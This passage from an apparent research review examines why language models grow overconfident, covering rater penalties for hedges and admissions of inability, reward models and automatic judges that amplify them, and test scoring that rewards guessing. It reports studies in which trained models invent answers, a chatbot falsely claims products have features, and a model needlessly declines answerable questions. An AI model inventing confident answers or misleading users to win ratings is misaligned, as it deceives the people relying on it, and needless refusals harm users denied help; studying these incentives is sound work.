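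Neither instruction mentions confidence. "Vanuatu's capital is an important political and economic centre" is vague but confident, while "I think it's Port Vila" is specific but hedged. A rater is sensible to prefer the second answer, and a developer who treats both as the same kind of evasion would wrongly discourage it.

### Correcting the penalty

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more hedged examples to preference data, training raters to recognise bias against uncertainty, and filtering the data with their phrase lists. They are wary of swapping the chosen and rejected labels because that could introduce new biases.

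Movva and colleagues tried swapping labels to correct a different preference. Arena users often voted for unsafe responses over refusals, so the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this preference was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its performance on other tests didn't measurably change.

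Bias against hedging would be harder to correct by reversing labels. The refusal feature mostly identified comparisons in which users had chosen the unsafe response, so reversing the label usually improved it. The uncertainty feature in the Helpful and Harmless dataset covers justified doubt, needless doubt and responses that give no answer, and reversing its labels would reward all three. Developers would first need to know which hedged answers were wrong, and preference data rarely include that.

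## The view that people object to a missing answer, not to candour

On this view, a rater who asks for the capital of Vanuatu and reads "I don't know" gives a low score because they still don't know the capital. They would give a low score to any response that didn't answer the question, and they don't mind a model being open about its limits as long as it also helps. Two findings fit this view. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's score more than any other fault. Movva and colleagues found that raters in the Helpful and Harmless data penalised responses that expressed doubt or deflected instead of answering directly.

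Some predictions follow from this view but not from a simple dislike of doubt. An admission of inability should score badly, but giving the reason for it shouldn't lower the score further. Partial help should raise the score, and a hedge should lower it only slightly if the response still contains the answer.

### True answers, invented answers and admissions

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* tests this view most directly. In February 2026 the researchers showed 599 American adults 18 everyday questions each, such as "Should you wash chicken before cooking it?", with one response to each question. Some responses were true two-sentence answers. Others were invented answers, which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced by changing important details of the true ones. The rest read "I'm unable to answer that question." The researchers call these refusals, but they are admissions of inability.

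There were five groups. One never saw an admission, and the others saw either two or four among their 18 responses. Two of those four groups also saw a reason with each admission, either that the model couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining responses were true and half were invented. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied).

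| Admissions among 18 responses | Reason for the admission | True answer | Invented answer | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 | No | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants could partly tell which answers were false. They rated the accuracy of the true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of the invented ones at about 3.1. But every group that saw both an invented answer and an admission was more satisfied with the invented answer, by more than a point.

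The effect of giving a reason is the best evidence that participants weren't objecting to candour. Adding "as I found conflicting information" to "I'm unable to answer that question" reveals more about the model's limits but still doesn't supply the answer. Among participants who saw only two admissions, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the model gave a reason, though it should have fallen if openness put people off. The reasons didn't reliably make the model seem more confident, so a preference for confidence doesn't explain the rise. Among participants who saw four admissions, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be chance. A good reason seems to help much more when admissions are occasional than when they are frequent.

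The researchers also measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, which is how much a person wants definite answers and dislikes uncertainty. Admissions scored lower than answers on satisfaction by 1.96 points among people with a low need for closure and by 1.93 among people with a high one. If discomfort with doubt caused the low scores, the gap should have been larger in the second group. The trait did affect opinions of the system as a whole. People with a high need for closure rated the system that always answered 0.41 points above the ones that sometimes didn't.

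### What the experiment leaves open

Every admission in the experiment withheld the whole answer, and no response gave a partial answer or a hedged one such as "I'm not sure, but probably not." The results therefore show that people rate no answer below a wrong answer, but not how they would rate an uncertain answer. The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores for admissions, because it asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer" when an admission contained no answer.

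The questions were also ones that a good assistant can answer. Participants who asked whether tap water is safe to drink and were told that the model couldn't say had reason to think the model was poor. Needless admissions of inability are a real fault, and raters are right to mark them down. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions that had answers.

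Participants did not judge answers to be more accurate when they came from a model that sometimes admitted it couldn't answer. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the caution in this experiment wasn't discerning, because admissions replaced true answers as often as invented ones. Exactly half of the answers given were false in every group, so participants were right not to trust the cautious models more. A model that admitted inability mainly when it was about to be wrong might earn more trust, but the experiment doesn't test that.

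### Refusal language in PRISM

Ratings of live conversations point in the same direction, though less clearly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 models from late 2023. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response's text and estimated how each feature related to the ratings of responses to the same message.

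Responses with more refusal or disclaimer language scored lower, by 2.14 points for each standard deviation of that feature. Cautious phrases such as "consult a professional" made almost no difference (0.05 points, well within chance). So participants seem to have tolerated caveats attached to an answer but marked down phrases that often mean there is no answer, as this view predicts. But the cautious phrases on the list were mostly warnings about risk. Someone who warns you to be careful with bleach may be certain about what bleach does, so the result is little evidence of how participants rate "I think" or "perhaps".

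The 2.14-point penalty is for a typical difference in how many such phrases the responses contain, holding constant their length, their relevance to the prompt and the model that wrote them. The penalty for a whole refusal is likely to be larger, because the estimates for other features probably capture some of what participants disliked about refusals. For example, refusals tend to be short, and longer responses scored much higher (5.56 points per standard deviation).

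The list of phrases also mixes several kinds of response. "I cannot provide" could introduce a safety refusal or an admission of inability, "I do not have personal opinions" is a refusal to take a side, and "as an AI" can precede a complete answer. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, perhaps because participants there saw a better reason for a model to hold back.

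### What people say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM participants gave seven qualities importance scores out of 100. Helpfulness had the highest average, at 89.6, followed by factual and informative responses (88.7), well-written and coherent responses (86.8) and safety (80.5). The survey had no questions about refusals or admissions.

On this view, the ratings and the stated values agree, because a refusal is neither helpful nor informative. Chen and colleagues found that participants saw responses with more refusal language as less helpful. But participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict how heavily they marked such language down. The study also did not measure whether responses were true, so it can't show whether people who say they value facts would prefer an honest admission to a falsehood.

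*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports that, after rating their 18 responses, participants gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. (The researchers label the item as reverse-coded, but a figure this high makes more sense as agreement.) Participants were neutral, at 3.03, about whether they would rather get some answer than none. Yet they had just given the lowest scores to responses that admitted being unable to answer. We should expect this if they have nothing against candour but dislike going without an answer.

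### Safety refusals are a different case

Much of the research on refusals concerns safety. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites Pasch's (2026) study of Chatbot Arena votes, which found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds compared with ordinary responses. That penalty can't be read as a penalty for admitting ignorance, because users may also resent the judgement behind a safety refusal.

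Studies of safety refusals can still show how much partial help is worth. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants each judged eight responses to questions that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. The researchers told them which motive to imagine. The responses either answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, refused and offered related information instead, or gave general information without the specifics, which the researchers call partial compliance.

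Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had in mind. They rated flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. Some help evidently makes up for much of the missing answer.

But partial compliance was also the least candid way to refuse. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it never mentions that the model is refusing. Participants liked it better than a response that openly declined and then offered related information. Perhaps the general information was more useful, or perhaps participants disliked the open refusal itself, in which case people do object to candour to some extent. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If a model learned to handle its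 own ignorance this way, it would answer the question about Vanuatu with a paragraph on the South Pacific and never mention that it didn't know the capital.

Raters also disagree with each other about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual choices behind two preference datasets and found that raters differed over which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that length was the most common cause of disagreement, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Safety refusals were a cause in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, and refusals based on a model's capabilities were a cause in 4% of each.

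One of the capability cases was the prompt "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" One model replied that it was not possible to evaluate the expression, while another offered a possible interpretation. The expression plainly means 27 minus 7, so the first reply was a needless admission, but not all the raters rejected it. This is evidence that raters don't universally dislike admissions. It doesn't show how common the dislike is, because the samples contain only pairs on which raters disagreed, which excludes any admission that every rater rejected. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a minority who preferred the admission would have no influence on the reward model.

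### Which hedges people accept

If people care mainly about getting an answer, they should object more to a hedge that leaves them with less of one. This fits the results of a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, in which participants relied on "I think it's" far more often than on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Both phrases introduce an answer, but the second comes close to taking it back. Reliance is not the same as preference, though, since someone could be grateful for a warning that persuades them to look the answer up.

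Research on human advisers also suggests that people don't reject all uncertainty. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites Gaertig and Simmons (2018) as finding that people did not necessarily respond negatively when advisers communicated uncertainty. It also cites Palmeira and Heath for evidence that an adviser can seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A model might likewise seem more expert if it hedged only on the answers it was less sure of, but not if it put "I think" in front of everything.

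People may find first-person doubt harder to accept. The same review of earlier work describes an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. In the experiment where giving reasons raised satisfaction with admissions, the reasons described the state of the evidence, and it made no difference whether the model said the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. That experiment did not test whether people accept doubt about the evidence more readily than doubt about the speaker, because no group saw a first-person reason such as "as I'm not confident enough".

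A better test would extend Fein and colleagues' paired comparisons to human raters and to several kinds of hedge. It would need to include both right and wrong answers, because a rater who accepts "the evidence is mixed" on a correct answer may be no better at recognising when the hedge is deserved.

### What a model learns from these ratings

Even if raters object only to a missing answer and not to candour, training on their ratings could still teach a model to invent answers, because a reward model learns from the scores and not from the reasons for them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* gives the example of a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. A user may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to "I'm not confident enough to answer", because it is at least a concrete answer.

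The satisfaction scores show how strong this incentive could be. On a scale where a right answer earns 1 point and an admission earns 0, a wrong answer ought to lose points. When admissions were rare and unexplained, participants' scores imply that a wrong answer earned about 0.7 points. Giving a reason lowered that to about 0.6. If a developer used these scores as a reward, a guess would earn more than an admission even when the guess was certain to be wrong.

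Better-targeted admissions would not remove the incentive to invent answers. Suppose a model gave nine true answers and nine invented ones, then replaced two of the invented answers with explained admissions. Each replacement would lower satisfaction with that response by about 1.08 points, so the average over the 18 responses would fall from 3.38 to about 3.26, even though the model had become more honest and no less informative.

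In the raters' defence, participants did not know the invented answers were false. Their average accuracy rating of 3.1 out of 5 suggests that they were unsure, and it can be reasonable to prefer an answer that might be right to no answer at all. Raters who compare two responses side by side may also be more careful than people who see one at a time, and the researchers did not train a model on these scores. But raters are usually unsure when a question is hard, which is also when a model is most likely to be guessing.

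Ratings of whole sessions might weaken the incentive. When participants rated the system at the end on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, the five groups did not differ measurably, even though individual admissions had scored so badly. Developers who collected such ratings would not be penalising each admission, but they would not be rewarding it either unless people could see that the model's other answers had become more reliable.

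## The view that reward models, automatic judges and test scoring matter more than raters

On this view, raters are only slightly biased against hedging, and most of the overconfidence comes from later stages of training or from scoring that involves no raters at all. A reward model can exaggerate the bias it learned from people. Automatic judges label much of the newer preference data, and they may penalize hedges more than people do. Tests that mark each answer right or wrong reward guessing, regardless of what raters prefer.

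### What reward models do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues found the first sign of a difference between raters and reward models. They gave OpenAssistant's reward model questions such as "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" with responses that contained only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the data behind this reward model, raters had preferred plain text to hedged text by only 9%.

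But the responses, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", stopped before naming a city, so the reward model may have been penalising the missing answer.

Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model on complete answers, along with four newer ones, one of which led a standard leaderboard for reward models. They used four sets of questions covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and added their hedging prefix to some answers. A reward model that followed their ranking would choose the hedged version of a wrong answer every time. The ranges in this table cover the four question sets:

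| Reward model | How often it chose the hedged version of a wrong answer | Same, after correction | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (points) | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
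| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Only the Allen AI model chose the hedged version of wrong answers more than half the time, and it did so on only one question set. Hedging the right answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a hedged right answer scored lower than a plain wrong one more often than it scored higher. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest penalty of the five, so Zhou and colleagues' probe probably exaggerated its bias against hedges.

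The far more extreme figures in the second column are not directly comparable with the human data, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. If raters chose the plain version 54.5% of the time, a reward model could learn a gap of just 0.18 against hedges. If it applied that gap to every answer, the plain version would win every comparison. A reward model that chooses the hedged version 1% of the time may therefore reflect only a slight preference among raters.

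The loss of accuracy is better evidence of exaggeration, because a hedge can reverse the order of a right and a wrong answer only if its penalty is larger than the gap between their scores. On a general test of reward models, the average gap between better and worse responses was 10.68 for Skywork Qwen 8B. The gaps on these questions may be smaller, but a penalty of 0.18 seems unlikely to lower that model's accuracy by 23 points.

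### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues found a cheap way to correct the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, h, before reducing it to one score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that mostly represents the hedge. For each new response they then removed the part of h that lies along p and computed the score from what was left:

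h′ = h − (p · h) p

After the correction, the accuracy penalty almost disappeared, and the average score on the general test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also usually preferred the plain version of the right answer on questions they got right, and the hedged version on questions they got wrong. The models seem to have had some information about when they were likely to be wrong, but before the correction their bias against hedging outweighed it.

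The same method worked less reliably on stated confidence. The researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the answer was right. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. The Llama model's preferences already contained useful information about correctness, and the correction removed some of it. Developers would need to test the method on each reward model before applying it.

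Fein and colleagues studied only questions with checkable answers. They found the incentive in strong recent reward models but did not train any language models on the scores, so their results do not show how much such training would change a model.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on reward model scores in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first attached random confidence scores, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to copies of the same response. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the original data marked the response as rejected.

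Then they trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a standard RLHF method. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 20.8 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 76.4% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for a confidence score | 22.2 | 77.5% |
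| Same prompts, with a recalibrated reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% |
| Same prompts, with rewards adjusted for confidence | 4.6 | 77.0% |

The third and fourth rows provide the best evidence that a reward model's bias carries over into a trained model. Both used the same training prompts and differed only in the reward model. Training with the original reward model raised the error slightly above its starting point, while training with the recalibrated one nearly halved it. The recalibrated reward model had learned to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and the reverse on rejected ones.

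Ordinary PPO lowered Llama 3's calibration error in nine of the twelve comparisons Leng and colleagues report, although they write in their summary that it made calibration worse. Accuracy rose in most of these comparisons, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model remained just as confident. For their other model, Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO made little difference to calibration, and adding the confidence prompts had mixed effects. So the experiment supports the narrower claim that a biased reward model can make stated confidence less well calibrated when it scores that confidence.

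The adjustment in the last row works like a bet. If r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of such rewards and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average earns 0.8 extra, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. At 50% confidence, the score doesn't change. Because the bonus is linear in the stated confidence, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards stating the true probability. The adjustment also relies on the reward model's scores to determine which answers are good.

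### Models before and after preference training

Comparisons of the same model at different stages of training are older and less controlled. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues prompted three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples of good responses, and one trained further with RLHF. Only the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges, so the change appeared after fine-tuning, although OpenAI may have changed other things between releases. They also compared Llama 2 base models with chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

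Leng and colleagues found a similar change in two pairs of publicly available models from 2023 and 2024. The models' confidence scores on CommonsenseQA were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards. One pair, two versions of Tulu 2, does not fit easily with the view that reward models are the problem. The later version learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its overconfidence must have come from the comparisons or from the way DPO generalised from them.

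None of these comparisons shows whether people, reward models or the training method caused the change. They also cover models that are two or three years old, and developers have since changed their training methods.

### How training enlarges a small gap

Even a reward model that reproduced raters' preferences perfectly could produce a large change in behaviour. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. The usual objective, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* also sets out, is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If b is the strength of that penalty and p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, the best possible result is a model with

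p(y) proportional to p0(y) exp(r(y)/b)

Suppose that raters choose plain answers over otherwise identical hedged ones by 54.5 to 45.5, which is what Zhou and colleagues' 9% amounts to if it means nine percentage points. The reward gap is then the natural logarithm of 54.5/45.5, or 0.18. If the starting model hedges 20% of its answers, the odds of a hedged answer against a plain one are 0.25. With b = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(−0.18/0.1), which is 0.165:

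0.25 × 0.165 = 0.041, so the new hedging rate is 0.041/1.041, or about 4%

Four in five hedges disappear, although nearly half of the raters preferred the hedged version. With the same rater preferences, the hedging rate would fall only to about 17% if b were 1, and to below 1% if b were 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the reward gap is the same for every answer, whereas a good reward model would penalise hedges less when the answer is wrong. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training continues to the optimum, though developers often stop earlier. It ignores other differences between responses. The value 0.1 is illustrative, because b means little without the scale of the rewards. That scale varies widely across Fein and colleagues' five reward models, with an average gap between better and worse responses of 20.22 for one and 0.005 for another.

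This result supports both people who blame raters and people who blame training. Without the raters' bias, training would have nothing to amplify, but a developer could keep most of the hedges by choosing a larger b, although the model would then learn less from the raters' other preferences.

### Automatic judges

Developers use automatic judges both in tests and in the making of preference data. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five automatic judges from 2023 and 2024 on answers to factual questions. They inserted common hedges and strengtheners, drawn from Zhou and colleagues' lists, without changing the content. The judge saw a reference answer each time and had only to decide whether the response was correct. This table shows how often each judge accepted right answers that GPT-4 had written:

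| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges also made every judge except GPT-4 Turbo better at rejecting wrong answers, but only because those judges rejected hedged answers more often in general. When the judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, all five did worse if the right one was hedged. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%.

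People did much better than the automatic judges. Nine human judges, three for each kind of wording, graded 100 of the same items and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that hedging doesn't put off people who know the right answer, and that the automatic judges were reacting to something people ignore. It doesn't show how raters behave without a reference answer, which is how they usually work.

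Some of the hedges were strange. In one example from the dataset, the response to a question about a television character begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives the name. A judge might reasonably hesitate over a response that first denies having an answer.

Hedging can also lead a developer who relies on an automatic judge to choose the weaker model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%. The hedges lowered GPT-4o's Bradley-Terry score by about 1.57, more than four times its original lead of 0.35.

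*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) gives reason to distrust some of the larger figures. Datta and Baitalik tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). In a five-question pilot, the judge accepted 95% of plain correct answers but only 60% of hedged ones. Some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. After they rewrote the sentences and expanded the test to 320 questions, the judge accepted 99.8% of the plain answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones.

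The penalty for hedging returned when the judge compared two answers side by side. When both were right and differed only in wording, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four a tie. Yet it preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one only twice in 1,280 comparisons. The judge seems to have used confidence as a tie-breaker, although the instructions allowed it to declare a tie. Datta and Baitalik caution that short factual questions favour answers that look like the reference, so the preference may not extend to longer responses.

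A judge that gets the facts right and uses wording only to break ties can still have a large effect on training, because each comparison in preference data must have a winner and many responses in a training set are about equally good. A reward model trained on these 1,280 comparisons, with the four ties split evenly, would have a gap of about 6.5 between plain and hedged wording, compared with 0.18 for the human split above. Under the same assumptions as before, a model that initially hedged 20% of the time would almost stop hedging even with b = 1.

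### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much of the problem can arise without raters, reward models or automatic judges. Models first make things up because of how they learn from text. If a model can't distinguish false statements from true ones, it will sometimes produce false ones. Later training could teach it to admit when it is unsure, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers optimise their models for these tests, so the models learn to guess.

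Suppose a model knows 60 of the answers to a 100-question test and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits it doesn't know the other 40, and about 70 if it guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its expected score to 40. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, among them GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the dominant tests to change their scoring. They think adding new tests for hallucination would help less, because the existing leaderboards would still reward guessing.

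This argument explains why models rarely admit ignorance, but not why they rarely hedge. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila" earns the same point as "It's Port Vila" if the grader checks only the city. A right-or-wrong test penalises hedges only if the grader marks right answers wrong because they are hedged. GPT-4o did this in Lee and colleagues' experiment, rejecting about a fifth of the right answers after hedges were added. Tests that use automatic judges to compare responses with reference answers, as Omni-MATH often does, may therefore discourage hedges as well as admissions of ignorance.

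The size of the effect is also unclear. The incentive to guess applies to every training question if a developer trains directly on right-or-wrong rewards, but it is much weaker if the developer only uses test scores to choose between finished models. Raters can't be responsible for the incentive that right-or-wrong rewards create, but they still judge ordinary conversation, where most questions have no answer key.

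### Whether reward models learned it from people

If a reward model learned to penalize hedging from raters, it makes little sense to blame the model instead of the raters. OpenAssistant's model supports this objection, because raters leaned slightly against hedges in the data that trained it.

The reply is weaker for many newer open models, which learned from machine-made labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes the usual method. Several language models respond to each prompt, an automatic judge scores or ranks the responses, and the developer keeps a winner and a loser. Data made this way helped to train Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used a method that doesn't need a judge. They paired a response from a large model with one from a small model in the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. If the large model hedges less, the training data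 will favour less hedged responses, even though no person or model compared the two.

Raters may still be partly responsible for the bias in machine labels, since the automatic judges may have learned to prefer confidence from earlier human comparisons. We also can't infer much about the leading commercial models from these open ones. Researchers could partly settle the question by having raters and an automatic judge label the same pairs of responses, training a reward model on each set of labels, and running Fein and colleagues' test on both. If the reward model trained on human labels penalised hedges nearly as much as the one trained on the judge's labels, replacing the judge with people would help little.

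## Whether the preference for confidence survives when people can check

A rater usually judges a response once and never learns whether it was right, but a user often finds out. For example, someone who flies to Luganville to see Vanuatu's parliament will discover that a chatbot gave them the wrong city. If people stop favouring confident answers once they can check them, developers could remove much of the bias by giving raters more time, better tools or information about how things turned out.

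### How often raters need to catch an error

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and can either admit it or confidently state something false. The admission scores f. The false answer scores s if the rater misses the error and c if the rater catches it. If raters catch such errors with probability q, the false answer scores on average

(1 − q)s + qc = s − q(s − c)

Suppose raters give an admission of ignorance a score of f, an uncaught error s and a caught error c, and they catch a fraction q of errors. A wrong, invented answer then scores (1 − q)s + qc on average, which is more than f when q is below (s − f)/(s − c). If an admission gets 2 on a five-point scale, an uncaught error 4 and a caught one 1, the threshold is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds. With those scores, a model that invents answers will outscore one that admits ignorance unless raters catch at least two thirds of the inventions.

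The satisfaction ratings in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* imply a higher threshold. Unexplained admissions scored 1.23 when they were rare, and true answers scored 3.75. If an unnoticed error scores as well as a true answer and a caught one gets the minimum score of 1, raters would have to catch 92% of errors before these admissions scored better than wrong answers on average. For explained admissions, which scored 1.91, the threshold is 67%. If raters score a caught error no lower than an admission, admissions won't score better however much raters check.

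Raters often fall short of two thirds, as Park and colleagues' readers did with missing steps and Hosking and colleagues' raters did with assertive responses.

Even when raters catch every error, guessing can score higher on average than admitting ignorance, because some guesses are right. If a correct answer scores 4, an admission 2 and a caught error 1, guessing has the higher expected score when the guess is more than one third likely to be right. To discourage such guesses, a developer would have to score caught errors lower or admissions higher.

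### Rating after the outcome

Raters might catch more errors if they gave their scores later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from before and after a customer learned how a choice had turned out. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who asked a chatbot for help choosing between three products, restaurants or courses. Only the chatbot could see a table of their features. The simulated customer made the choice and rated the chatbot, and the researchers used the ratings to train smaller Llama models.

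They also scored the choice itself. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing a product that lacked a needed feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $1,000 when an $800 television would have met their needs scored 0.8.

Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered the quality of the choices. In the shopping task, the average score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and the quality of the choices. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

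An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. But it can't change the television's resolution, so honest answers could get better ratings once the simulated customers could check the television, even if they disliked bad news as much as before.

This evidence is more about false promises than hedging. But the table sometimes left a feature unspecified, and then the honest reply was that the chatbot didn't know. The raters were also simulated, and a language model may react to disappointment differently from a person. But Liang and colleagues report that their method also improved both outcomes and satisfaction in an online study with people.

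### Players who learned the answer each round

Zhou and colleagues also ran versions of their trivia game in which players learned the outcome immediately after each choice. Without feedback, players had trusted most plain and strengthened openings and looked up most hedged ones. The researchers recruited 25 new players for each of three 50-round games with feedback. Players saw a question with a complete answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, and relying on a wrong one lost a point. Half of the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would score zero.

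In one game, strengtheners (phrases that express confidence) came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. Players chose correctly in 97% of rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones.

In another game, the first 20 rounds included five overconfident answers, which were wrong but came with strengtheners, and the remaining 30 rounds were calibrated. Players chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds, about what they would have scored by believing every marker (15 of 20). More worryingly, they reached only 86% in the later rounds, when the markers were reliable again. They also relied on hedged answers more often than players in the comparison setting (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong.

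In the third game, the five misleading answers were correct but hedged. Players started at 66% but recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence hurt their performance for longer than early underconfidence did.

Even with feedback, players relied on 73% of the confident errors in the first 20 rounds of the overconfident game. This was reasonable, because two thirds of the strengthened answers in those rounds were right. Relying on one gained a third of a point on average, and nothing in the wording showed which to doubt. Listeners in the witness experiments were harder on confident mistakes, but they were judging a person's credibility, while the players needed an answer and had no better source.

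The groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying. The game dates from 2023, but its results depend on how people read the wording rather than on what that year's models could do.

### Relying on an answer and approving of it

None of the players rated the answers. A player who sees "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" and looks up the capital may be glad of the warning, while a rater who compares the same response with "It's Luganville" may mark it down for its doubt. Reliance and reward also differ in Zhou and colleagues' figures. Players relied on strengthened openings about as much as on plain ones, but OpenAssistant's reward model scored the strengthened ones much lower.

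So the low reliance on hedged openings doesn't show that people dislike hedges. The 97% accuracy in the calibrated game shows that the markers were useful, but not that players would have voted for hedges. A player who followed the markers perfectly would have earned 25 points over the 50 rounds, compared with 0 for relying on everything. Raters who judge one pair of responses at a time can't notice that benefit.

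How people use a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* repeated the version without feedback with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language. Each judged 30 openings in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. They relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in ordinary Japanese, so "I think" may be weaker evidence of doubt there and may be less likely to make a reader search for the answer.

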